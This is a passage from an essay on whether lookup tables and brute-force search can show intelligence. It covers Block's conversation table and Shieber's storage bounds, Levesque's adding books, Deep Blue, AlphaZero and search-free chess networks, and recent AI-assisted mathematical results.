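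Shieber next estimates the largest store that physics could allow. Quantum theory suggests that nothing smaller than about 10⁻³⁵ metres across can hold information, which gives at most 10¹⁰⁵ bits per cubic metre. The part of the universe that could have affected any one place since the Big Bang is smaller than 10⁷⁹ cubic metres. The product is 10¹⁸⁴ bits, which he rounds up to 10²⁰⁰ to be safe. The base-2 logarithm of this is about 670, so a table that filled the universe could cover about 670 characters, or 140 words. At an ordinary speaking rate of 200 words a minute, the table would run out in less than a minute.

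The result hardly depends on the physical estimate, because the length of conversation a table can cover grows only with the logarithm of its storage. If Shieber had underestimated the capacity of the universe by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the table would cover about 4,000 characters, or four minutes of speech.

Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, shortened the limit further by considering how long the answers take to arrive. A store on the far side of the universe is useless if its signals cannot reach the judge before the test ends. His calculations give these limits, all for speech at 200 words a minute:

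| Storage available to the table | Longest test it could pass |
|---|---|
| The whole accessible universe | 36.6 seconds |
| The same, if the universe were ten times older | 37.2 seconds |
| Only what can send an answer before the test ends | about 27 seconds |
| The same, with a stricter limit from the theory of gravity | about 18 seconds |
| A sphere one mile in radius, with a terabit per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

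The stricter limit comes from research suggesting that the information a region can hold depends on its surface area, not its volume. Block suggested that the tapes might fit inside a human head if matter somewhere is infinitely divisible. Shieber uses the same research to argue against this, because the limit applies however finely matter can be divided.

These times slightly underestimate the limit for a real test. People type more slowly than they speak, and at 40 words a minute Shieber's 140 words would take three and a half minutes. In the tree version of the machine, only the judge's words count toward the limit, because the programmers store a single reply to each thing she might say. Allowing for both might stretch the limit to several minutes, still far short of Block's hour.

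The calculation answers half of Block's dilemma. Block said that his machine might postpone the explosion long enough to pass a reasonable test, and the calculation shows that a complete table cannot. His more economical variants might still do so. One restricts the conversation to an 850-word vocabulary, and another combines a fairly small number of stored trees with tricks like ELIZA's. Shieber's bound does not cover the second variant, because its replies do not all come from a table. Shieber claims only to have defeated Block's argument against the test, and says that some other argument might succeed.

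### Tables for adding numbers

Nobody knows exactly what a program has to do to hold a good conversation, so arguments about tables of stored conversation can become vague. In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, used a simpler task to challenge John Searle's Chinese Room. In Searle's thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following a rule book. Levesque replaced it with a Summation Room, where a man who cannot add receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers and must return their sums.

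The man could use a book that Levesque calls Book A, which has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, each with ten billion subsections, and so on to a depth of twenty. He turns to the chapter given by the first number, the section given by the second, and so on, until he reaches a printed answer and copies it out. Levesque agrees with Searle that this man is not adding, and would not be even if he had memorised the book. However, Book A would need 10²⁰⁰ entries, and Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10¹⁰⁰, so each atom would have to store about 10¹⁰⁰ entries.

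A partial table hardly helps. In 2009 the largest table anyone could build might have held 10²⁰ answers, so the probability that it included the answer for a randomly chosen list would be 1 in 10¹⁸⁰.

Book B, by contrast, is the size of a pamphlet. It contains a ten-by-ten table of single-digit sums and instructions for applying it column by column. To add 7 to 358, the man looks up 7 and 8 and finds 15. He keeps the 5, looks up the 1 with the next digit, 5, and finds 06. He keeps the 6, has nothing to carry to the 3, and writes 365. Levesque argues that a man who learns this book has learned to add, even if nobody tells him that the marks are numbers.

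Book B also contains a table, so looking things up cannot be the whole problem. Levesque tests this with two more books. With Book D, the man works on two digits at a time, using a table with a hundred rows and columns. With Book C, he uses a device that stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers, and applies it to the list one number at a time. Levesque counts both as addition, though with much larger "digits" than usual. But if the task were only to add two ten-digit numbers, the device would give the man every answer in one step, and Levesque would not say that he could add.

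The two books differ in whether their procedures extend to new cases. An extra page would let Book B handle lists of any length, but Book A could never handle a twenty-first number. Levesque concludes that no procedure can fake the sums for a long enough list. Any procedure small enough to exist must take the numbers apart, work on the pieces and combine the results, and he would call any such procedure addition, however strange. In 1962, Anatoly Karatsuba and Yuri Ofman published a fast way of multiplying that looks nothing like the school method, but everyone accepts it as multiplication.

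Levesque then argues, less convincingly, that conversation must be even harder to fake than adding twenty numbers because it is more complex. Every sum has one right answer, and the judge can pick the numbers at random, so a trick that works only on common cases would fail almost at once. In conversation, many replies are acceptable, people often say the same things, and a vague answer often passes. ELIZA had a few pages of rules and no understanding, yet its users kept talking to it. For conversation, the size argument works only if the judge asks unusual questions and insists on good answers.

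### Is the table really mindless?

The critics above accept Block's verdict on his machine but argue about whether it could exist. Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, rejected the verdict, though he also thought the table impractical. He estimated that even a judge who could type only 500 characters at a time, using mostly common words, would have about 10³⁶⁷ possible messages to choose from. An hour's conversation would multiply that number by itself some fifty times.

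McDermott asks where such a table could come from. Block imagined programmers who think of every reply in advance. McDermott objects that the judge would then be talking to the programmers after a delay, and he sees no length of delay that would change this. He proposes instead that the table could come from an accurate computer model of Aunt Bertha's mind, if psychologists had one. The model would take in each message, work out a reply, update its memory and wait for the next message. Many people would be willing to call such a model intelligent.

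Programmers routinely use software that rewrites a program to run faster without changing what it does. One standard change is to replace a loop, which repeats the same instructions, with several written-out copies of those instructions. McDermott shows that a series of such changes could turn the model into Block's table. The software would work out the model's reply and new memory for every possible first message, and store the results as a list of "if the judge types this, answer that". It would then do the same for every possible second message, and so on until it had covered the whole hour of conversation. The finished program would only have to look up its replies.

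No step changes what the program does, and McDermott sees no plausible step at which it would lose its intelligence. He concludes that nobody can dismiss out of hand the possibility that the table is intelligent. He thinks people find the table stupid because they picture a clerk who looks things up without understanding, and compare the clerk, rather than the whole system, with a person.

The argument has two weaknesses. A series of small changes can add up to a large one even if no single step is decisive, as when a man loses his hair one strand at a time. A more serious problem is that the software has to run the model on every message to write down its replies. McDermott calls the rewriting steps "perfectly mindless", but they carry out the model's own reasoning. All of Aunt Bertha's thinking happens while the table is being built, and the finished table only plays back the results. McDermott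 refused to credit a table written by programmers with the programmers' intelligence, on the ground that a delay makes no difference. If so, a table written by running a model would seem to be a recording of the model's intelligence in the same way.

McDermott does show that Block's verdict is less obvious than the verdict about paper clips. Such a table would contain a vast amount of organised information about how Aunt Bertha thinks, whether or not it counts as a mind.

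Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that this is because of its linguistic behaviour, not its processing. On his view, Block's example therefore supports a form of behaviourism. He cites Wittgenstein's view that, as far as psychology is concerned, there may be chaos inside.

The obvious defense is to look for something that the machine does and a person would not. Block and McDermott mention some candidates. The machine cannot discuss this morning's news unless someone has updated its tapes. A tree with one reply at each branch will give identical answers to two judges who type the same things, so they could expose it by comparing transcripts. The machine also has no stored replies to give after its hour is up.

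Block replies to some of these objections. An intelligent castaway would not know the news either, and people also stop talking when they die. A critic can answer that death interrupts an ability that would otherwise continue, whereas the table has run out of answers. Block agrees that this is a real difference, but he points out that the critic is now asking what the mechanisms of language would do without the limits set by memory, motivation and survival. That question already relies on a theory of what goes on inside. Block's reply seems stronger, at least for an hour-long test. However, the exchange also shows how unusual his example is. As McDermott points out, the argument works only if the test has a fixed time limit and the judges cannot compare notes before they decide.

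### What a size limit rules out in real systems

An observer usually knows roughly how much a real system can store. If the system has modest storage and does well in a long, unpredictable conversation, she can conclude without looking inside that it is not a complete lookup table. She needs both facts, because neither behaviour nor storage size alone could rule out the table.

Large language models, which people often suspect of merely repeating what they have read, store far too little to work like Block's machine. Suppose a model consists of a trillion 16-bit numbers, or 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. By Shieber's formula, a table of that size could cover conversations of about 44 characters, or nine words, and a thousand times as much storage would add only about ten characters. Language models can keep up a sensible conversation for far longer, on subjects the user chooses.

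Their training text does not contain the answers either. By Block's figures, there are about 10¹⁵ sensible twenty-word sentences, and so about 10³⁰ pairs. Nobody has written down more than a tiny fraction of these pairs, let alone a good reply to each. But a model may have stored the answers to many common questions, along with whole passages of text, so a user who asks only common questions learns much less about the model than one who makes up her own.

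Ruling out a table in this way requires several conditions, the most important of which is that the judge can ask anything. A list of 1,000 published exam questions needs a table of only 1,000 answers, which would fit on a phone, so Shieber's calculation does not rule out a table when a system scores well on such a list. Nor does it rule one out in a demonstration where the presenter chooses the questions. Shieber compares a conversation to a kind of proof that convinces only the person who conducts it, because a reader of the transcript cannot tell whether the questions were a surprise.

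The system must also be working alone. Jones's method takes almost no memory and would work for a game of any length. Shieber mentions a similar fraud in computer security, where an impostor impersonates someone by forwarding each challenge to the real person and returning the answer. A small program that secretly forwarded every question to a human expert would pass a conversation of any length. Limiting its storage would not expose it, so the judge would have to cut its connection to the outside.

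If a system passes under these conditions, it must use rules that each cover many cases. In McDermott's example, a judge says "My name is Pradeep" and later asks what her name is. A complete table needs a separate branch for Pradeep, Fred, Michio and every other name, while a program that can store the name and insert it later needs only one. McDermott does not let the table use such devices, because a program that uses enough of them is no longer a table. To fit Block's 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations in a computer, a program would need savings of this kind on an enormous scale.

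Such rules show that a system generalises, but it may do so only shallowly. ELIZA's template for "you" and "me" also covers an unlimited number of sentences in very little space, but its replies soon stop making sense. Good replies over a long conversation are much better evidence, though they don't show how much the system could do with the same rules outside conversation.

An observer who seriously suspected a complete table should therefore raise her estimate of the system's general capability when she learns the system's size. One who had already done the arithmetic would have given the table almost no probability, so ruling it out should hardly change her estimate. Her remaining doubts would be about mixtures of stored answers and a large bag of tricks, like the one Block mentioned, which a limit on storage does not rule out.

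## Exhaustive search in chess and other board games

Chess has too many positions to store a good move for each one, so a chess program has to work out most of its moves as it plays. For decades the strongest programs did this by examining enormous numbers of possible continuations. One of them, Deep Blue, beat Garry Kasparov in May 1997 and became the standard example of a machine that does something clever using an unintelligent method.

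### How a program searches a game

In a typical chess position a player has about thirty legal moves, and the opponent has about thirty replies to each. That makes about 900 possible sequences after one move by each player and about 729 million after three moves each. Programmers picture these possibilities as a tree that branches at every turn. Noughts and crosses is small enough for a program to follow every branch to the end of the game. In chess, the program has to stop at some depth and use an evaluation function to score the positions it has reached. This formula adds up such things as the pieces left on each side and the safety of the kings.

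The program then works backwards. At each of the opponent's turns, it assumes the opponent will pick the continuation worst for the program, and at each of its own turns, it picks the best. It plays the move that gives it the best result if both sides choose this way.

A technique called alpha-beta pruning lets the program skip many positions without changing its final choice. Suppose the program has found that a knight move leaves the game level at worst. It then considers a bishop move and finds a reply that captures the program's queen. It can ignore the other twenty-nine replies, because the bishop move is already worse than the knight move. If the program always considered the best moves first, it would have to score only about 54,000 of the 729 million positions. Programs can skip even more positions by dropping moves that merely look bad, at the risk of dropping a good one.

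### Deep Blue

Deep Blue ran its search on 30 processors and 480 chips that IBM designed only for chess. Its evaluation function used about 8,000 features of a position, and the engineers set many of the weights by hand with advice from grandmasters. For the first moves of a game, it used an opening book of about 4,000 positions and a database of master games, so it relied partly on stored answers.

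*A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001) puts Deep Blue's speed at 200 million positions a second and Kasparov's at two. James Somers's profile of the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, excerpted in The Dish's *An Architect of A.I* (2013), gives Deep Blue a maximum of 330 million a second and Kasparov only a few dozen positions per decision. Over a three-minute move, Schaeffer's figures come to 36 billion positions for Deep Blue and 360 for Kasparov. The human figures are guesses, but anyone who examines so few positions has to choose them extremely well, and much of a grandmaster's skill must lie in that choice.

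Deep Blue was selective too, though much less so. Herbert Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within ten years. In a February 1996 New York Times report, which The Spokesman-Review ran as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, he admitted that he had expected selectivity, not brute force, to bring computers level with people. He still said Deep Blue was thinking, because it could recognise useless possibilities and discard them. In his view, people and Deep Blue both combined brute force with selectivity, but in different proportions.

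### What Hofstadter and McDermott concluded

Hofstadter predicted in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that no program built only for chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that could do so would have general intelligence, and might say it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

By February 1996, Hofstadter had changed his mind. Deep Blue had just lost a match to Kasparov but won the opening game. "I used to think chess required thought," Hofstadter told the New York Times. "Now, I realize it doesn't." He added that Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, since Deep Blue's play showed only that one can bypass deep thinking in chess, "the way you can fly without flapping your wings".

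Hofstadter had believed that only general intelligence could produce chess at Deep Blue's level. Deep Blue plainly lacked general intelligence, so he revised his opinion of chess and hardly needed to change his low opinion of the machine. Strong play therefore became weaker evidence of general intelligence in other machines.

Drew McDermott, who later defended Block's lookup table, had told his students after the 1996 match that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players. McDermott (1997) admitted in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* that he had been wrong. He agreed that Deep Blue was not really intelligent, but he attributed this to its narrowness rather than its use of search. It could not recognise a chess piece or discuss the game it had just won. He was willing to call it "a little bit" intelligent within its tiny domain.

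McDermott also compared Deep Blue to an aeroplane, but drew the opposite conclusion. He wrote that denying that Deep Blue thinks about chess is like denying that an aeroplane flies because its wings don't flap. Hofstadter likens thinking to flapping, which is one way of getting the result, while McDermott likens it to flying, which is the result itself. They could disagree about this even if they agreed on every fact about Deep Blue.

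McDermott mainly argued against the complaint that Deep Blue searches "blindly". He said that any real explanation of intelligence must show how it arises from steps that are not intelligent, as it presumably arises from neurons in the brain. If a grandmaster unconsciously compared the board with 10,000 positions he had studied, we would call it insight because the right position "just occurs" to him. If a computer made the same comparisons, we would see how laborious they were and think less of it. This is a good answer to people who object only that the individual steps are unintelligent, but not to those who object to how the steps fit together, since two systems built from equally blind steps may differ greatly in what else they can do.

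The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in MIT Technology Review's *Higher Games* (2007) that, as far as anyone knows, Kasparov's brain is a massively parallel search engine like Deep Blue, with excellent ways of avoiding unlikely branches. He wrote that crediting Kasparov with "insight" only means that Kasparov cannot explain how he finds good moves. Dennett is right that a player's ignorance of his own method doesn't show that the method is special, but it doesn't show that the method resembles Deep Blue's either. Dennett concedes that the two would explore search trees of dramatically different shapes.

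Hofstadter had a separate objection. In another excerpt from Somers's profile, Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, he grants that Deep Blue plays very good chess but says this reveals nothing about how people play. This is a criticism of the research, and Deep Blue's owners might readily accept it because they were trying to win.

### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

After the 1996 match, the technology forecaster Paul Saffo asked what "the new arbitrary measure" would be and suggested the board game Go. Go has many more legal moves than chess, and nobody had managed to write a good evaluation function for it by hand. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. One of its neural networks identified promising moves, on which the program concentrated its search, and another estimated who was winning. In an earlier match, AlphaGo had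 evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue did against Kasparov.

AlphaGo first learned from records of human games. Its successor, AlphaZero, started with only the rules and learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. It used the same learning procedure for all three games, but each game needed its own trained network.

Marta Halina, a philosopher at the University of Cambridge, asked in *Insightful Artificial Intelligence* (2021) whether AlphaGo meets the standards that psychologists use for creative problem solving in animals. Psychologists say an animal shows insight when it solves a new problem by trying out actions in its mind rather than by physical trial and error. Halina argues that AlphaGo has something like this ability, because its search plays out possible futures before it chooses a move. But it lacks another part of creative problem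 solving, the ability to use what it knows in other domains.

The second game against Lee gives her comparison some support. AlphaGo's search found a move that, by its own estimate, a human player would choose about once in 10,000 times. However, AlphaGo had the exact rules of Go, so it could predict exactly how any move would change the board. An ape that stacks boxes to reach a banana has a harder search in a way that Go cannot test, because it has to learn what boxes do and may imagine it wrongly.

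### Chess without search

Later programs play strong chess without searching during the game. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used Stockfish 16, a leading search program, to score every legal move in every position from 10 million games on the website Lichess. They trained a network to predict the scores. To play, the network rates each legal move once, and the program picks the move with the highest rating.

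In fast games against people on Lichess, the largest network reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. Ruoss and colleagues also held a tournament between programs. On the scale they used, a player 400 points ahead should score about ten points out of every eleven.

| Program | How it chose a move | Tournament rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Move-suggesting network alone | 1777 |
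| AlphaZero | Search with 400 simulations | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero, an open-source successor | Move-suggesting network alone | 2292 |
| Leela Chess Zero | Search with 400 simulations | 2858 |
| Largest network of Ruoss and colleagues | Network alone | 2299 |
| Stockfish 16 | Search, 0.05 seconds per legal move | 2711 |

Search still adds more than 500 points to AlphaZero or Leela's move-suggesting network. Even so, good play no longer depends on it.

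The network solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, and only 1.33% of the starting positions had appeared in its training data, so it had not memorised its answers. But its training scores came from a great deal of earlier search, which took Stockfish the equivalent of 8,864 days on one processor. In that respect the network is a little like McDermott's table of Aunt Bertha's replies, except that it also gives good answers in positions that Stockfish never scored for it.

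The same skill can therefore come from methods that differ greatly in what else they can be used for. Deep Blue's chips were useless for anything but chess. AlphaZero's learning procedure also works for other games whose rules a programmer can write down. Training on Stockfish's scores is a method that should work wherever a strong system already exists to learn from, but Ruoss and colleagues think the trained model is unlikely to become much better than that system. They also report results for GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a language model that was not built for chess. It had the lowest rating of the systems they tested against other programs on Lichess, but it was the only one that could also discuss other subjects, such as poetry.

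### Looking ahead inside a network

A network that runs without search code may still have learned to look ahead. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for this in Leela's network, without its usual search, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves but a weaker version does not. In one, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network only recognised that such sacrifices tend to work, it would not particularly need to represent the rook's later move to h4.

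Leela's network keeps a separate set of internal numbers for each square of the board. Jenner and colleagues slightly altered the position in a puzzle, ran the network on it, and copied the numbers for one square into a run on the original puzzle. Copying the numbers for the square where the player's next move would land, h4 in the example, reduced the probability of a correct first move from 50% to 13% on average. Copying those for most other squares had a much smaller effect.

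They also found a part of the network that often carries information from that later square back to the square of the first move. Cutting that single connection, out of about 1.5 million, could reduce a 50% probability to 18% or lower in more than a tenth of the puzzles. They then trained a simple classifier on the network's internal numbers to predict the square where the player's next move would land. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a classifier trained on a network with random settings.

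Jenner and colleagues tested only difficult positions and a single line of play in each. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs that the network also considers alternative lines. When he disrupted the squares used in one winning line, the network often switched to another. He also found traces of moves up to seven turns ahead, counting both players' turns, though the seventh was faint. So the absence of search code does not show that the network plays by pattern recognition alone.

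A network can also look ahead and then fail to act on what it finds. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela's network would have chosen if it had stopped at each of its internal stages. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate stage had the right move but the final stage replaced it, even though the look-ahead was working normally. About 87% of the puzzles involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. When Sandmann and colleagues pushed the network's internal state away from its preference for safe play, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. A learned habit had overridden look-ahead, the reverse of AlphaGo's famous move, in which search overrode a habit learned from human games. An observer who knew only that Leela's network could look ahead would have expected too much of it.

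### Search and learning as general methods

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training systems by trial and error), thinks the usual complaint that brute force isn't general is backwards. His essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) argues that AI researchers keep trying to build human knowledge into their systems, and that general methods able to use more computation keep overtaking those systems. He gave chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision as examples. Search and learning are the two methods that seem to keep improving as computers get faster. By his account, chess researchers who had relied on human knowledge were poor losers, and complained that brute force was neither a general strategy nor the way people play.

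Critics who dismissed Deep Blue as "just brute force" were objecting to its most general part, the search procedure, which would work for any two-player game with clear rules and no hidden information. Its 8,000 hand-chosen features, its opening book and its chips tied it to chess, and much of that was expert human knowledge.

A general method does not necessarily produce a general system. AlphaZero's training procedure can produce a network that plays chess, shogi or Go, but the network trained on chess cannot play Go. To judge that network, an observer needs to know what the network itself can do. The breadth of the procedure is better evidence of what its designers could build next. The method also depends on exact rules and a clear winner, which many tasks lack.

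Human knowledge is still useful even in chess. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero Team, 2024) describes networks with a design adapted to the game. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that these networks beat their own plainer ones of similar size while using less computation. Sutton could reply that more computing power will eventually erase this advantage, which may be true but is hard to test without a date.

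### The AI effect

People in the field have long complained that whatever a machine achieves soon stops counting as intelligence, a pattern they call the AI effect. In 1979, Hofstadter passed on a version under the name Tesler's Theorem, after the computer scientist Larry Tesler, which says that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. Many reactions to Deep Blue fit this pattern. An article in the Washington Examiner said that computers playing chess do not reason or think but "simply calculate". The logician Selmer Bringsjord called an essay "Chess Is Too Easy". According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Blues for Deep Blue*, he granted that computers might one day beat grandmasters regularly, but held that they would never be the intellectual equals of their creators.

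Some of these people were learning from the machine, and others were changing their criteria for intelligence because the machine had met them. One can tell them apart by asking whether someone who knew the method could name in advance tasks the system would fail, and then testing the system on those tasks.

Criticism of Deep Blue holds up well for tasks other than playing chess. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, pointed out after the 1996 match that the program could not answer elementary questions about the game. His *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* gives the example of whether a bishop now on a black square will ever stand on a white one. A beginner knows that it won't. Anyone who understood that the program only searches and scores positions could have predicted the failure.

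The critics' judgments about chess itself were much less accurate. In 1985 it was reasonable to expect a program that relied on search to capture a piece without seeing the punishment beyond its search horizon. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov recalls beating 32 machines that year and escaping trouble against one with a sacrifice it should have refused. Davis thought Kasparov won in 1996 because he could step back from the game, find Deep Blue's weaknesses and exploit them. Davis allowed that a later program might overcome this, and one did within about a year. The weaknesses were real, but faster and better search made them too rare to keep Kasparov from losing.

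Ruoss and colleagues give a small but clear example of a successful prediction. Their network receives the current position but not the earlier moves, so it cannot detect when it is about to repeat a position for the third time, which allows a draw. It also puts all nearly certain wins in the same category, so it may switch between winning plans without finishing any. Both problems appeared in play. In one game, a smaller version chose a checkmate in five moves over one in three.

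The prediction has to match the method the program actually uses. A fortress is a position in which the weaker side can hold out however long the stronger side tries to break through. A program that counts pieces and stops at a fixed depth will tend to rate the stronger side as winning, because searching more moves ahead never quite resolves the outcome. One of the networks built by Monroe's team found the only move that held such a fortress and rated the position a draw. A critic who still predicted the piece-counting program's mistake would be wrong about this network.

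Other objections are not testable predictions. In 1996 the philosopher John Searle dismissed Deep Blue by comparing it to a pocket calculator and said that human intelligence requires consciousness. This was a claim about what intelligence is, so no chess result could have changed his mind. Hofstadter, who had given up on chess as a test of intelligence, told the same reporter that music and literature require a soul. Unlike his view of chess, this belief did not come from Deep Blue.

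The newer network that Ruoss and colleagues trained is a strong chess player that does no explicit search when it plays, yet it can only rate chess moves. This is evidence against the most popular explanation of Deep Blue's narrowness, which is that it relied on brute-force search.

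## Mathematical proofs found by large-scale search

When OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution in September 2026, Tristan Buckmaster, one of the mathematicians involved, called it "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment" in a statement that De Toffoli and Duede quote. The comparison is partly apt because a program looking for a proof, like one looking for a chess move, can consider a great many candidates and has a definite way to tell when it has succeeded. But a chess player chooses among about thirty moves, while a mathematician can write down almost anything next, including a new definition, so a search for proofs depends far more on where its candidates come from.

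### Generate and check

In generate-and-check, a model makes many attempts at a problem and a separate verifier discards the wrong ones. The verifier may be a proof checker such as Lean, a set of tests for a computer program, or a calculation that checks a proposed example. The method can work even if nearly every attempt is wrong, as long as some are right and the verifier rejects all the wrong ones.

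If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, then all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

| Chance of success per attempt | 100 attempts | 10,000 attempts | 1,000,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |
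| 1 in a trillion | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 100 million | 1 in a million |

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, a search has an even chance of success after about 0.7/*p* attempts. A tool that works once in a hundred tries will seem brilliant to someone who sees only the successes and useless to someone who runs it once. In the bottom row, even a million attempts will almost certainly fail. If the model never produces an idea that the proof needs, *p* is zero and more attempts won't help.

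The chance *p* that one attempt succeeds falls towards zero as proofs get longer, because the chances of getting each step right multiply. If a proof has 100 steps, with ten plausible options at each step and only one that is useful, pure guessing succeeds once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts. A model that picks the right step 90% of the time finishes about one proof in 38,000, so it has an even chance of success after some 26,000 attempts. At 95%, it needs only about 117. In this example, that modest improvement in judgment helps more than two hundred times as much computing. The proof checker cannot provide the same improvement, because it can confirm that a step is valid but not that it is useful, and most valid steps do not help complete the proof.

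The formula also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, which may not be true of real tools. Suppose a tool solves 1% of 1,000 problems on its first run, roughly the rate Tao gave for the Erdős problems in the spring of 2026. This could mean that the tool has a 1% chance on each problem, in which case a hundred runs will solve about 634 of them. It could also mean that the tool can always solve ten of the problems and never the other 990, in which case a hundred runs will still solve ten.

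The verifier matters more as the search grows. If one attempt in a million is correct, and the verifier accepts one in 10,000 incorrect attempts, it will pass about a hundred incorrect proofs for every correct one.

The number of attempts is therefore useful evidence. A system that finds a proof on its first try can probably solve other problems of similar difficulty. One that needed ten million tries might also solve them, but only if someone can pay for ten million more and a verifier exists.

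### AlphaGeometry and the Olympiad medals

*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system. It solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from past International Mathematical Olympiads, a contest for the world's best secondary-school students. An average gold medallist would have solved about 26.

AlphaGeometry combines a language model with a symbolic engine, a program that applies fixed rules to deduce every fact it can about a diagram. If the engine doesn't reach the fact to be proved, the language model adds a point or a line and the engine tries again. For example, to help prove that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles, the model can add the midpoint of the base. This splits the triangle into two matching halves, from which the engine can deduce that the angles are equal.

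Choosing which constructions to add, the language model's job, seems to be the part that needs insight, but the engine solved 14 of the 30 problems without the language model. Searching more candidates helped less than one might expect. The full system kept 512 candidate constructions at a time, and it still solved 21 problems when the researchers cut this to 8.

Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* that even more of the problems can be solved without a language model. Wu's method, which the mathematician Wu Wenjun developed in the 1970s, turns a diagram into polynomial equations and uses algebra to check whether the conclusion follows. Trinh and colleagues had reported that it solved 10 of the 30 problems. Sinha and colleagues found that it solves 15, and that it solves 21 when combined with older deduction programs like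 AlphaGeometry's engine, on a laptop with a limit of five minutes per problem. Wu's method also solved two problems that AlphaGeometry had not, so together they solve 27.

Most of AlphaGeometry's result therefore needed no learning. The comparison also shows that a readable solution is little evidence of breadth. AlphaGeometry's proofs are lists of geometric steps that a good student could follow, while Wu's method produces long algebraic calculations that give almost no sense of why the theorem holds, yet neither method can do anything outside geometry.

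Google DeepMind entered two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, in the 2024 Olympiad. They solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People first translated the problems into formal language. AlphaProof then proposed steps for Lean to check, and on the hardest problems it kept training on variations of the question for up to three days, whereas human contestants get nine hours for all six problems. In 2025 an advanced version of Google's Gemini and an experimental OpenAI model each scored 35, enough for gold. Both were general language models that answered in ordinary English within the contest's time limits.

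The methods gave reason to expect a much larger difference on other tasks than the medals alone, which suggested a year of steady progress. AlphaProof could only work on questions that had been stated formally, whereas a model that reasons in English might be able to use the same skill elsewhere. In September 2025, Google and OpenAI ran general models on the problems from the world finals of a university programming contest. Gemini solved ten of the twelve, and OpenAI's models solved all twelve. These results matched the expectation, although contest programming also has precise questions and an automatic judge. Calling the models "general" also needs a small qualification, because Google had given its Olympiad model a collection of worked solutions and some tips on Olympiad problems.

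### A page of numbers and a vast search

The 2026 results are much harder than Olympiad problems, and readers who judge them by appearance will often be wrong about how they were produced.

| Result | Published form | Can people follow it? | Effort behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elliptic curve of rank at least 32 | One equation and 32 points | Yes | A search of about 10¹⁹ curves |
| Counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture | Very short | Yes | Unclear when it appeared |
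| Quasi-Riemann hypothesis | A written proof | Yes, after expert study | Part of a batch in which most results took one prompt |
| Riemann hypothesis | 17 million lines of Lean, soon cut to 76,000 | Only in part so far | Months of work by an expert with Claude |
| Breakdown of the Euler equations for an idealised fluid | A written proof, also in Lean | Yes | Three mathematicians with heavy AI assistance |

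An elliptic curve is an equation of the form *y*² = *x*³ + *ax* + *b*. Its rank is, roughly, the number of independent starting points needed to generate all its solutions in fractions. Most curves have rank 0 or 1. The record was 28 for eighteen years, then 29. In August 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the engineer Ava Howell posted curves of rank at least 30 and at least 31. Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* that Claude beat the old record in days.

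By November, three curves of rank at least 32 were known. Samuel Li, an engineer and amateur number theorist who helped to find two of them, told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that he and others had searched about 10¹⁹ curves. At that rate, a search one-hundredth the size would have had about a 3% chance of finding any. The large search succeeded because Noam Elkies of Harvard had already raised *p*. All the records came from a technique he introduced in 2006, which takes slices of a special surface on which curves of high rank are unusually common.

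The result does not show how the curve was found. *Rank ≥ 32* (Elkies, Klagsbrun and Li, 2026) gives the equation of one curve and 32 points on it, which fill about a page, and someone who had found the curve through sudden insight would have posted the same page.

Quanta Magazine presented the race as a sign of AI's current limits. Nobody knows whether ranks can grow forever, and one of the record holders, Blair Butler, said that progress on this question would need "some kind of genuine new idea". That describes the method fairly, since no list of curves, however long, could show that ranks have a ceiling. But Quanta's judgment of AI systems was soon out of date, because the day after the article appeared on 19 November, Alpöge, again working with Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Nor was the lack of a new idea about ranks specific to machines, since Butler's collaborator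 Lewis Combes saw no hint that anyone, human or computer, had one.

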